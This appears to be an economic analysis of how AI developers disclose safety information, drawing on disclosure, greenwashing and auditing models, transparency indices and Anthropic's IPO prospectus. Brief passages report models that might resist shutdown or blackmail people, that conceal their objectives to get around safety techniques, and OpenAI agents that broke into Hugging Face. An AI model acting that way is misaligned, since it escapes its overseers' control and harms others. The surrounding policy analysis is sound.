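Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) dropped the premise that outsiders know whether a company has information to disclose. Suppose that each developer has run the jailbreak test with probability 0.5, and investors cannot tell which ones have. Developers without results are worth 60 on average and have nothing to publish. A developer with a result of 50 or 30 gains by staying silent, because investors cannot distinguish it from those without results and value every silent developer at 53. If the probability of having run the test were 0.9, investors would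 value a silent developer at only 39, so a developer with a result of 50 would publish and only one with a result of 30 would still gain by staying silent.

A developer can prove that it ran a test by producing the results, but can rarely prove that it did not run one. Outsiders have a similar difficulty with reports of misuse. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic published an account of threats it had disrupted, including a surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. If a rival publishes no such report, the absence is as hard to interpret as a short list of incidents.

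The freedom to hide a bad result also makes testing more attractive. When half of developers test, a developer that tests is valued at 67 on average, because it publishes only good results, while one that does not is valued at 53. If every developer had to publish whatever it found, both figures would be 60, and testing would no longer raise a developer's expected valuation, though it might still test to improve its model. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose safety tests could deter some developers from testing rigorously.

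### Readers who do not notice what is missing

Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that sceptical readers can force a single, fully informed company to disclose everything, as long as disclosure is free and outsiders can verify it. Readers can be sceptical in this way only if they know what the company could have published. Someone who reads a system card without knowing which tests a careful developer would run is unlikely to notice a missing test. Many users never open a system card or could not interpret one. Researchers who score developers against a fixed list can find omissions for users, but this affects developers only if customers or investors respond to the scores.

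### Choosing among results

A developer that runs several tests can publish only the ones it passes, and readers cannot tell from a published pass how many tests it ran. Suppose that a careful developer passes any given test with probability 0.9, a careless one passes with probability 0.5, and outsiders initially believe that a developer is careful with probability 0.4. If the developer ran only one test, a published pass raises that belief to 0.55. If it ran five independent tests and published one pass, the belief should rise only to 0.41, because even a careless developer had a 97% chance of passing at least one.

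*Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) defines greenwash as the selective disclosure of good environmental or social information that leaves an overly positive impression. A company can do this without making a false statement. The paper uses cases like these two. In 2003, activists criticised the cruise company Royal Caribbean for promoting its advanced wastewater treatment, which it had installed on 3 of its 26 ships. A US government programme let electricity companies report on individual projects instead of their total emissions, and participants reported reductions between 1995 and 2003 while their actual emissions rose.

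### Why more auditing can produce silence

Lyon and Maxwell modelled a company with two activities. Each turns out well for the environment with probability *r* and badly otherwise. By the time the company reports, its manager has learned each outcome with probability *θ*. The manager wants a high share price and can publish or withhold proof of an outcome, but cannot fake it. Investors know *r* and *θ* and use Bayes' rule to interpret the report.

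A company that knows only of good outcomes publishes them, and one that knows only of bad outcomes publishes nothing. A company that knows of one good outcome and one bad one can publish both (full disclosure), only the good one (partial disclosure, or greenwash) or neither.

An activist investigates any company that reports a good outcome and leaves out the other activity. With probability *α* the activist proves that the company hid a failure and imposes a penalty *P*, for example through a boycott. The activist punishes the company for hiding the failure, not for the failure itself, so a company that publishes nothing faces no penalty. The expected penalty for greenwash is *αP*. If *αP* is zero, every company with a mixed record greenwashes. If *αP* is at least as large as the difference in value between a good outcome and a bad one, no company does. Companies with *r* below 1/(2 − *θ*)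 then disclose everything, and those with *r* above it publish nothing.

The same model can describe two developers that have each passed one safety test and failed another. Suppose a pass is worth 50 and a failure nothing, and each developer had an even chance of learning any given result (*θ* = 0.5). Outsiders expect the trusted developer to pass 80% of its tests and the distrusted developer to pass 30%. The table shows what each would be worth, after the expected penalty, if investors correctly anticipate its usual behaviour.

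| Developer | Expected penalty | Publishes only the pass | Publishes both | Publishes neither | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 5 | 78 | 50 | 67 | Only the pass |
| Trusted | 30 | 60 | 50 | 64 | Neither |
| Distrusted | 5 | 54 | 50 | 18 | Only the pass |
| Distrusted | 30 | 35 | 50 | 18 | Both |

With a low penalty, both developers publish the pass and hide the failure. With a high penalty, the distrusted developer publishes both results, because the pass improves its reputation and the failure surprises few people. The trusted developer publishes neither, because outsiders already expected it to pass, so the pass adds little, while admitting the failure would hurt it a good deal. If it says nothing, investors will think it quite likely that it has no results.

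Lyon and Maxwell propose making companies' ignorance less believable. As *θ* approaches 1, companies with mixed records move towards full disclosure whatever their reputation, because investors no longer accept that a silent company may not know its own record. An environmental management system would have this effect because it requires a company to measure its environmental impact. In the model, companies have no reason to adopt one voluntarily, since they would lose an excuse for silence. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be a fixed list of tests that outsiders know it runs on every model.

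Some evidence supports the model. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to the environment in their annual reports. Companies in environmentally sensitive industries were also more likely than others to disclose their carbon emissions after shareholder resolutions against them. Both findings concern companies with poor reputations, which the model predicts will become more open. They do not show that well-regarded companies disclose less. Lyon and Maxwell's closest evidence for that is a set of interviews in which many managers worried that publicising good works would look self-serving.

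AI developers face much the same choice between full, partial and no disclosure, and those with listed shares have a similar motive. The audit is harder to reproduce because the activist has to prove what the company knew when it made its report, and Lyon and Maxwell stress that later outcomes cannot show this. Outside researchers may discover that an AI model is dangerous without learning whether the developer knew before release. As long as few outsiders have the access to find out, the expected penalty, *αP*, is probably small, and Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts that developers with mixed records will publish selectively. If auditors gain real access but punish only misleading claims, silence becomes the greater concern. Punishing silence as well would stop developers from avoiding penalties by disclosing nothing, but it would also penalise those that had no results to disclose.

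Other assumptions in Lyon and Maxwell's model fit AI developers less well. The company in the model cannot lie, whereas a developer can make false statements about its internal monitoring that outsiders cannot check. Investors in the model eventually learn both outcomes, but a developer's investors may never learn whether an AI system could have helped to build a weapon. Lyon and Maxwell also took the company's environmental conduct as given, so their results concern what companies reveal and do not show whether audits make companies more careful.

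### Public evidence on promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments on testing, public reporting and the protection of model weights (the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy of the model). Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House set up no way to check whether they complied. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of compliance in what the 16 companies had published.

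Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored companies using documents available by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The average is given as 54% in the published paper's abstract, 53.3% in its results section, and 52% in the abstract on the proceedings' website.

The average score for securing model weights was 17%, and eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9% in one place, but that cannot be right, because with eleven zeros and no score above two-thirds, it could not exceed 21%.) Only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme to detect insider threats. All 16 companies, however, described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk named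 in the commitments.

This pattern is consistent with selective disclosure, but it would also appear if few companies did the work. A zero means only that the search found no sufficient public document. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything, and some may have withheld security details to protect their security. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights, so some disclosure seems compatible with good security.

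A point also doesn't prove good conduct. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Several companies earned points for marking AI-generated images and sound because they made no models that generate them. The commitments were worded so vaguely that the two people who independently scored each item agreed only 76% of the time. The study did not measure what companies did before they signed, so it cannot show whether the commitments changed their behaviour.

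### Falling scores for transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of large general-purpose models on what they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), gave 13 companies an average of 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The 2024 and 2025 averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and left only nine unchanged.

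Other signs of a decline depend less on the choice of indicators. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Most companies published evaluations of their models' risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model may do well only because it was trained on the questions, so readers need this information to interpret even an accurately reported score.

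Five leading developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle, whereas if unravelling worked, the companies with the best evidence would gain by publishing it and the others would have to follow. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to stand out. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* likewise attributes the differences between companies mainly to their own priorities.

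Refusing to take part is also ambiguous. One company told the researchers it did not consider itself an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a business serving enterprises, and a third said its team was too busy. Microsoft declined despite having scored 73.3% in the White House study, so its refusal is only weak evidence that it had nothing good to report.

Companies can also raise their scores on the index by putting more effort into reporting. After the researchers sent companies their initial scores, the average rose by nearly ten points, mostly because companies clarified or added to their disclosures. The index covers subjects such as water use and the cost of training as well as safety. A high total therefore shows that a company publishes a great deal, but readers interested in safety have to look at the individual indicators.

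### A model released before its safety report

Google was one of the first companies to sign the White House commitments, which included publishing a report with safety evaluations for each significant new model. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without such a report. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental. She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish a model card, its version of a system card, when the model became generally available. The card came out about three weeks after the release.

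Doshi told outsiders that the tests existed, but they had to take her word for it until the card appeared. Investors in Dye's model know less, because they can't tell whether the information exists. A careful developer in a hurry and a careless one with poor results could both have given Doshi's answer. The card's eventual publication makes lasting concealment less likely, although people had been using the model for weeks by then. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has met them. If this commitment had required the report on the day the public could first use a model, labelling the model experimental would not have affected the deadline.

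## How investors and users screen developers

Customers screen a developer by setting a condition it must meet to win their business. A single customer could have done this on a small scale by waiting three weeks for Google to publish its safety evidence in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card before using the model. Developers will change their conduct only if enough customers do this, and people have little reason to insist on evidence when somebody else would bear the harm.

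### What each group sees and can lose

| Screener | What it sees | What it can demand | What it loses by trusting a careless developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual user | The product, system cards, news reports | Very little beyond the standard terms | The subscription, private data, the cost of wrong answers |
| Business customer | The same, plus its own tests | Contract terms and security reviews | Failed projects and claims from its own customers |
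| Small shareholder | The prospectus and later filings | Nothing alone, but it can sell | At most the value of its shares |
| Large investor | The same, plus whatever it negotiates | Conditions on its investment | At most the value of its stake |

A catastrophe could harm all users as members of the public, but one user's purchase barely affects that risk. A user who cancels a subscription is still exposed to what other customers do with the same model.

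Business customers are in the best position to demand evidence. They now provide most of OpenAI's revenue, up from about 30%, according to Ryan in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*. A bank about to sign a large contract can test the model on its own documents and ask for compensation if the model leaks them. It has less reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a weapon, because the answer would not affect the bank's use. Individual users mostly rely on what developers publish about themselves, such as Anthropic's web pages describing how it is meeting its voluntary commitments.

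Investors get more detailed documents than users do, and US law makes a company liable for misleading statements in its prospectus. Many investors are members of the public. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reported that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its November initial public offering (IPO) for small investors.

Large investors can negotiate for more, but some are also the developer's suppliers. Anthropic planned to sell a further $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). It has also agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $31 billion on Microsoft's, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by Mowshowitz (thezvi). Google and Microsoft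 therefore earn money when Anthropic trains and runs more models, and could lose some of that business if it paused for a long time for safety.

Outside shareholders also have little power after they buy. Anthropic's founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. This lets them resist shareholders who want an audit as well as those who want to cut safety work.

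Even well-informed shareholders would undervalue safety, because they cannot lose more than they invested. Suppose a developer is worth 100, and a catastrophe would destroy it and do 1,000 of harm to other people. If the annual chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% for a careful developer and 1% for a careless one, carelessness costs shareholders an average of 0.9 a year and everyone else 9. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company that could not pay the damages. Insurance would help if insurers charged careless developers more. But *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to prospective shareholders that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

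Investors choosing between Anthropic's shares and its bonds can ignore the worst outcome because, as thezvi points out, both would perform identically if the company killed everyone.

A shareholder with a small stake also has almost no influence on the overall risk. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which AI agents divert computing power from the work their owners intended, and more diversion makes an economy-wide loss more likely. Each owner allows for the possible loss but takes its probability as given, so owners together can invest too much in AI. In a version with two sectors, they can also invest too little in one of them. The model doesn't cover developers who mislead shareholders, but shareholders are in a similar position, because each can sell to avoid a loss on the shares without making a catastrophe any less likely.

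### When few users understand a certificate

*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) asks whether competition leads AI providers to offer a reliable model when many users cannot recognise one. The paper is a theoretical preprint that has no data and has not been peer reviewed.

Two providers each choose between a basic model and a more reliable one. A user of the reliable model gains *v* from its lower error rate but loses *ℓ* because it is slower. A provider that offers the reliable model pays *c* more for each use, plus a fixed cost *F* to develop it. It can buy a certificate of reliability, which is always accurate, but only a share *λ* of users understands it. The others judge by speed and price. Users also prefer one provider for reasons unrelated to reliability, such as software that already works with it, and *t* measures the strength of these preferences.

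On average, users therefore see an advantage of *λv* − *ℓ* in the reliable model. If only one provider offers it, and each sets the price that maximises its own profit, that provider earns the following before its fixed cost:

(3*t* + *λv* − *ℓ* − *c*)² ÷ 18*t*

If both developers offer the basic model, each earns *t*/2. Suppose *t* = 1, *v* = 1, *ℓ* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.2, and nobody pays for certification, so *λ* is the share of users who can already recognise reliability.

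| Users who understand | Price of the reliable model | Its share of users | Profit before fixed cost | Profit if both stay basic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.17 | 48% | 0.467 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 1.20 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 1.37 | 58% | 0.681 | 0.5 |

A provider would lose by offering the reliable model when 20% of users understand, even if the model cost nothing to develop. If 80% understand and its rival keeps offering the basic model, the provider would spend up to 0.181 on developing the reliable one.

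Society would gain from spending more than that, because users who do not understand reliability still benefit from it. Each user of the reliable model gains 0.7, net of the delay and the extra cost. When 20% of users understand reliability, one reliable provider would raise total welfare if its fixed cost were below 0.338, but both providers offer the basic model whatever the fixed cost. Zhang and colleagues call the region where this happens the quality trap. It still exists when 80% of users understand, but only for fixed costs between 0.181 and 0.401.

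Clearer certificates reduce the trap by increasing the number of users who will pay for reliability, while legal liability makes the basic model more expensive to supply. With these numbers, an expected liability of 0.5 for each use of the basic model would raise the reliable provider's profit to 0.642, the same as it would earn without liability if 70% of users understood the certificates. A minimum standard that forced both providers to offer the reliable model would raise welfare if each provider's fixed cost were below 0.35. Zhang and colleagues prefer standards that vary by use, since someone drafting a party invitation may reasonably want the cheaper model. They also warn that heavy liability can deter useful products and that some harms are hard to trace to a provider.

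In this model, users who cannot interpret a certificate do not become suspicious when there isn't one, like readers who overlook a missing test in a system card. The model fits large customers less well because they can hire someone to read the evidence.

The model includes only benefits to users, so it understates the problem for catastrophic risks. Suppose users receive a fifth of the benefit of reliability and people who have bought nothing receive the rest. Even if every user understands the certificate, the advantage they see is only 0.2 − 0.1, the same as when only users benefited but just 20% of them understood the certificate. Better labels cannot correct this, but making the developer liable to victims could, if it were able to pay. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy groups is already suing Anthropic and other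 developers for allegedly building models that they knew could cause catastrophic harm.

### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how people choose AI systems when some are bad and the available information is incomplete. They recruited 330 people online, who each made ten decisions in each of three tasks: judging whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, which the researchers called lemons, only 15%. Participants earned a bonus of 30 coins, about £0.10, for each correct answer.

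Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. The researchers did not tell participants how many, only that the share would stay the same. They gave participants different amounts of information:

- With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names.
- With partial disclosure, they also saw an accuracy rating, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons.
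- With full disclosure, they saw the quality of the training data as well, and could identify a good system with certainty.

Six groups of 50 participants covered each combination of disclosure (none or partial) and number of lemons. A seventh group of 30 had full disclosure with nine lemons. After each decision, participants learned whether the answer was right and received a new set of ten systems, so they could learn how common lemons were but could not stay with a system that had worked.

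Earlier studies suggested that people would get about 55% of these decisions right on their own. The table compares the accuracy they could expect from delegating with the ratings' effect on their earnings.

| Lemons among ten systems | Accuracy of a random system | Accuracy of a highly rated system | Extra coins from ratings, per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% | 36 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 24 |
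| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 8 (not statistically significant) |

An average participant with no disclosure should therefore have delegated every decision when there were three lemons and none when there were six or nine. With ratings, delegating was also worthwhile when there were six lemons. In fact, participants in the no-disclosure and partial-disclosure groups delegated 60% of decisions with three lemons, 48% with six and 33% with nine. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and their estimates did not improve significantly over time.

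The ratings did not significantly change how often people delegated, but they helped those who delegated choose better systems. With six lemons, the ratings offset almost all of the harm from doubling the number of lemons from three. With nine, most of the highly rated systems were lemons, and people still delegated when they would have done better alone.

Full disclosure raised earnings by 91 coins per ten decisions compared with no disclosure. Participants almost always avoided the lemons, yet they delegated only 57.7% of decisions, even though they could see a system that would be right 90% of the time. This cost them an average of 147 coins out of the 810 they could have expected over the whole experiment. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI, but the experiment did not separate these explanations.

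Participants had several advantages over real users who try to judge safety. They knew within seconds whether an answer was right, they lost money when it was wrong, and the ratings they saw were accurate, though incomplete. They still misjudged how common lemons were after 30 rounds, so users of a credence good probably won't learn how common careless developers are. More encouragingly, one incomplete rating improved participants' choices, as long as most highly rated systems were good. The experiment cannot show how sellers would have responded, because the researchers fixed the quality of the systems and what participants saw.

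### Learning about developers from the media

Users can also leave the checking to journalists, who can uncover things that users could not discover themselves. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's contracts prevented departing employees from criticising the company, and OpenAI then removed the clauses. Users can recognise other problems without this help. In the same month, a Google search feature suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, which anyone could see was bad advice, and Google improved the feature after widespread ridicule.

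*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, by Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, uses both cases to motivate a model in which media are a source of reputation. Developers make safe or unsafe products, and safe ones cost more to make. Users can adopt every product, adopt none, follow careful media that charge for their investigations, or follow free media whose recommendations are no better than chance. Over time, users and developers copy the strategies that earn the most.

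Careful media identify a developer's conduct correctly with probability *q*. From the model's payoffs, safe development earns more than unsafe development when

(2*q* − 1) × share of users who follow careful media × value of a customer > cost of safety

Suppose a customer is worth 1 to the developer and safety costs 0.2. If the media are right 90% of the time, developers gain from being safe once more than a quarter of users follow the media. If the media are right 60% of the time, developers break even only if every user follows the media.

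The model has no stable state in which everyone cooperates. When nearly all developers are safe, users have no reason to pay for investigations, so they start to trust every product. Some developers then become unsafe, users start to follow careful media again, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle requires some users to adopt unsafe products, which would be unacceptable if the harm were catastrophic.

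The argument also assumes that journalists can find out whether a developer is safe. They can do this when an employee talks or a product fails in public. They would find it much harder to check whether a model could replace a weapons specialist.

### Investors who reward a good safety score

Investors who care about safety can make safety-washing worse. *Can Investors Curb Greenwashing?* (Cartellier, Tankov and Zerbib, 2024) models the equivalent problem for the environment. Each company has a true environmental value, which it can improve at a cost. Investors cannot see this value and rely on a rating agency's score, which the company can also raise through publicity. The score moves back towards the true value gradually as the agency does its analysis, and suddenly when a scandal exposes part of the gap.

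Investors accept a lower return from companies with high scores, so these companies can raise money more cheaply. This gives companies a reason to improve their conduct and also to promote themselves. In the model, publicity counts as greenwashing if it exceeds the company's real improvement at the time and the score is already at or above the true value.

A simplified, single-period version of the model with invented numbers shows why a stronger reward can increase both safety work and publicity. Suppose investors pay a developer *w* for each point of its safety score. Safety work worth *a* points costs *a*². Publicity worth *p* points costs *p*²/4, and the developer collects a share *s* of the reward for it before outsiders correct the score. The developer earns most by choosing *a* = *w*/2 and *p* = 2*ws*.

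If *w* is 1 and *s* is 0.5, the developer does 0.5 points of safety work and 1 point of publicity. If investors double the reward, the developer doubles both, so the gap between them grows from 0.5 points to 1. If outsiders correct the score quickly enough to lower *s* to 0.25, publicity no longer exceeds safety work, whatever the reward.

In the full model, companies greenwash if publicity is cheap enough compared with real improvement, outsiders learn the truth slowly enough, or the company is impatient enough. Investors can also penalise companies when a scandal exposes an inflated score. The penalty limits how far companies let the score rise above the true value and makes them do more real work, but it does not determine whether they greenwash.

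Cartellier and colleagues also consider investors who compare each company's score with the average. Companies then do much less to publicize themselves and much less to really improve, because they only need to outperform their peers. This is a reason to be careful with rankings of AI developers, since a developer can come first by being slightly better than careless rivals.

Monthly data on companies around the world from December 2015 to December 2022 give the model some support. The average flow of environmental publicity was positive in 98.8% of months, and companies publicized more when their scores fell and less when they rose. The data do not measure greenwashing itself, so they do not show how much of the publicity was misleading.

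The conditions for greenwashing probably hold for AI developers. Describing a safety programme is much cheaper than running one, and outsiders are slow to learn whether the description is accurate. A developer that is about to sell shares may also care a lot about its reputation over the next few months. Scandals correct scores only if they are fairly frequent and reveal something about the company. If catastrophic failures are rare, people who examine developers directly have to do more of the correcting.

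The premise that investors reward safety is less certain. Cartellier and colleagues could draw on earlier research finding that polluting companies pay more for financing, by about 1.5 to 2 percentage points in the United States. If investors do not similarly reward AI safety, the model predicts less safety-washing aimed at investors and less safety work done to please them. Customers or regulators could still reward safety.

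### What Anthropic told prospective shareholders

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, it devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in the prospectus for the IPO of SpaceX, a rocket company that also develops AI.

Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist being shut down or blackmail people to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company also wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, which might make their alignment harder to measure. Models do a growing share of its coding and safety research, so a misaligned model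 could undermine the work meant to detect it.

These admissions are only weak evidence that Anthropic is careful. Jay Ritter, an IPO specialist at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list many kinds of risk in such filings. Shareholders can sue over a known risk that a prospectus omits, so careful and careless developers alike have reason to disclose it. A long list may therefore reflect good legal advice rather than care. The statement about concealed objectives is more informative because it is specific and casts doubt on Anthropic's own safety tests.

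A prospectus is also written for people who might lose money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the filing contained little about the risks to everyone else and called for a second kind of prospectus to cover them. Some risks affect both groups. Anthropic warned, for example, that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation, so investors in a careful developer could still lose money because of a careless one.

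Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety because it wanted to look like a normal company. In his reading, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei gave a stronger assurance, saying that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required and would not yield to business pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Eleven days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models.

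An investor who relied on Mowshowitz's reading would probably not have expected that pause. This suggests a company may understate its commitment to safety when it thinks investors would rather hear about growth. If so, safety-washing is only one way developers adapt their claims to their audience.

OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare with Anthropic's. It filed confidentially for an IPO, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In November 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, said the company would be ready to list in 2027 but did not announce a date or a decision, according to Vedomosti's *OpenAI будет готова к IPO в 2027 году* (2026).

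### Whether buyers respond to safety

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, publishes safety grades that users and investors could use to compare developers. In December 2025 it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, the highest grade awarded, and Google DeepMind a C. It gave five others, including Meta and xAI, a D or D minus. A customer choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI would have learned little from their identical grades. The developers with the best grades also had some of the most capable models, so their sales cannot show whether customers cared about the grades.

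Revenue after a safety incident may not be a better test. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by 70% between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Ryan, even though its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Brockman attributed the growth to a doubling of sales to businesses, which he said resulted from investments made over time. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew more slowly, by 45%, to $16.8 billion.

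OpenAI's sales grew substantially despite any customers it lost over the incident, but they might have grown faster without it. Businesses that had signed contracts before July may not have been able to leave at once, and some may not have connected a security test that went wrong with the product they used.

Differences in capability make the comparison with Anthropic especially hard to interpret. Mowshowitz attributed Anthropic's slower growth mainly to the quality of its models. He wrote that customers disliked several of its releases, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. He also mentioned problems with how one Anthropic model retained customers' data, and a possible seasonal fall in use. In the same quarter, Anthropic was in court over the US defence department's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and told investors that the dispute might lead customers to delay purchases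 or demand extra protection in their contracts. Some customers may have left because of the dispute rather than for reasons related to safety.

Share prices are no easier to interpret. After publishing its 93 pages of risks, Anthropic sold shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day. But its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, as Moran reported. Investors may have discounted the price for safety risks and still thought the company's growth justified paying more than $83. They may also have already known about most of the risks, because Anthropic had discussed them publicly for years.

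Total revenue cannot show how many users switched for safety reasons, because new customers can more than replace those who leave. A better test would compare changes in individual customers' behaviour after an incident with changes among similar customers of a developer that had no incident at the time. It would also have to account for new models released during the same months and for customers who value both safety and capability. A company that moves to a model less likely to exceed its instructions may be trying to reduce the risk to the public, or may just want software that follows instructions.

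## How often to audit and how heavily to fine

Customers and shareholders put little steady pressure on developers to make accurate safety claims, so accuracy depends largely on auditors who can see a developer's records and on the penalties for any lies they expose. But audits take a long time. METR spent eleven weeks on one question about Anthropic, and a single system card makes many claims. Auditors therefore have to choose which claims to check, and lawmakers have to set fines that deter lying even though most claims go unchecked.

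### Paying to find out

Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) concerns an investor who finances a business but cannot see its profits without paying for an inspection. If repayments depended on profits that nobody checked, the owner would report whichever profit required the smallest payment. The investor does best to ask for a fixed repayment and inspect only when the owner claims to be unable to pay. This is much like an ordinary loan, where bankruptcy serves as the inspection.

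An auditor with little money should likewise check the claims that would benefit a liar. A developer has more to gain from falsely saying that its model is below the CB-2 threshold than from falsely saying that it has crossed it, because a developer whose model has crossed the threshold has to justify its safeguards. The distinction is less clear for AI than for loans, because a reputation for dangerously powerful models can also attract investors, as critics of Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview suspected.

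In Townsend's basic contract, the investor inspects every time the owner claims to be unable to pay. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989) that random inspections can do better. Suppose ten developers make the same claim, an audit always exposes a lie, and a liar who is caught loses two and a half times what the lie was worth. Auditing four of the ten at random is enough to make lying unprofitable, at 40% of the cost of auditing them all. This works only if the developers cannot find out in advance which four the auditor will choose.

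### The deterrence condition

Real audits miss some lies. Let *p* be the probability that an auditor checks a claim, and *d* the detection rate, the probability that the audit exposes the claim if it is false. Let *g* be what the developer gains if outsiders believe the lie, and *f* the fine if the auditor exposes it. An exposed developer loses the gain and pays the fine, so lying earns *g* − *pd*(*g* + *f*) on average. It does not pay if

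*pd*(*g* + *f*) ≥ *g*

In the earlier example, investors valued a developer at 100 if they were sure it was careful and at 20 if they were sure it was careless, so a successful lie was worth 80. The table shows how often an auditor would have to check the claim to deter that lie.

| Detection rate | Fine | Required probability of an audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 120 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 320 | 0.4 |
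| 0.5 | 0 | Impossible |

Without a fine, a developer caught lying about safety ends up where it would have been had it told the truth. Any chance of escaping detection then makes lying worthwhile, so audits could deter it only if they always took place and always caught the lie.

The condition also assumes that a developer loses its gain when the lie is exposed. A developer that has already sold shares at an inflated price may keep the money unless a court orders it to pay some back. If it keeps the whole gain, the condition becomes *pdf* ≥ *g*. With a detection rate of 0.5 and a fine of 120, the lie would then not be deterred even if every claim were audited.

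Raising a fine costs the state almost nothing, whereas an audit takes skilled people months. The argument that the cheapest deterrent is a very high fine with very few checks usually starts from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treated offenders as people who weigh gains against expected penalties. But a developer cannot pay more than it owns, and courts may be reluctant to impose a fine far larger than the harm.

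Audits can also condemn accurate claims by mistake. Suppose this happens 5% of the time, the detection rate is 0.5, and the auditor checks claims just often enough to deter liars. An honest developer then loses 8 on average, whether the fine is 120 with frequent audits or 320 with rare ones. Raising the detection rate to 0.8 reduces this loss to 5. More accurate audits therefore lower the average loss to honest developers, whereas a larger fine only concentrates it on fewer of them.

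Fines do less to prevent honest mistakes, although a developer that fears being fined for one may test more carefully or say nothing.

### When the auditor decides whether to look

The calculation so far treats the frequency of audits as fixed. An auditor that can choose how often to audit will skip audits to save money when it expects to find nothing, and developers can anticipate this. Economists call this an inspection game.

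Suppose that an audit costs the auditor *k* and that exposing a false claim is worth *V* to it. If a share *q* of claims are false, an audit brings an expected benefit of *qdV*. When that is more than *k*, the auditor checks everything and careless developers stop lying. Once they stop, the auditor has no reason to check, and they start again. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which the auditor does equally well by checking or not, and careless developers do equally well by lying or not. The auditor is indifferent when

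*q* = *k* ÷ (*dV*)

With *k* = 1, *d* = 0.5 and *V* = 10, a fifth of claims are false, regardless of the fine. The fine affects only how often the auditor must audit to keep developers indifferent, which is still *g* ÷ (*d*(*g* + *f*)).

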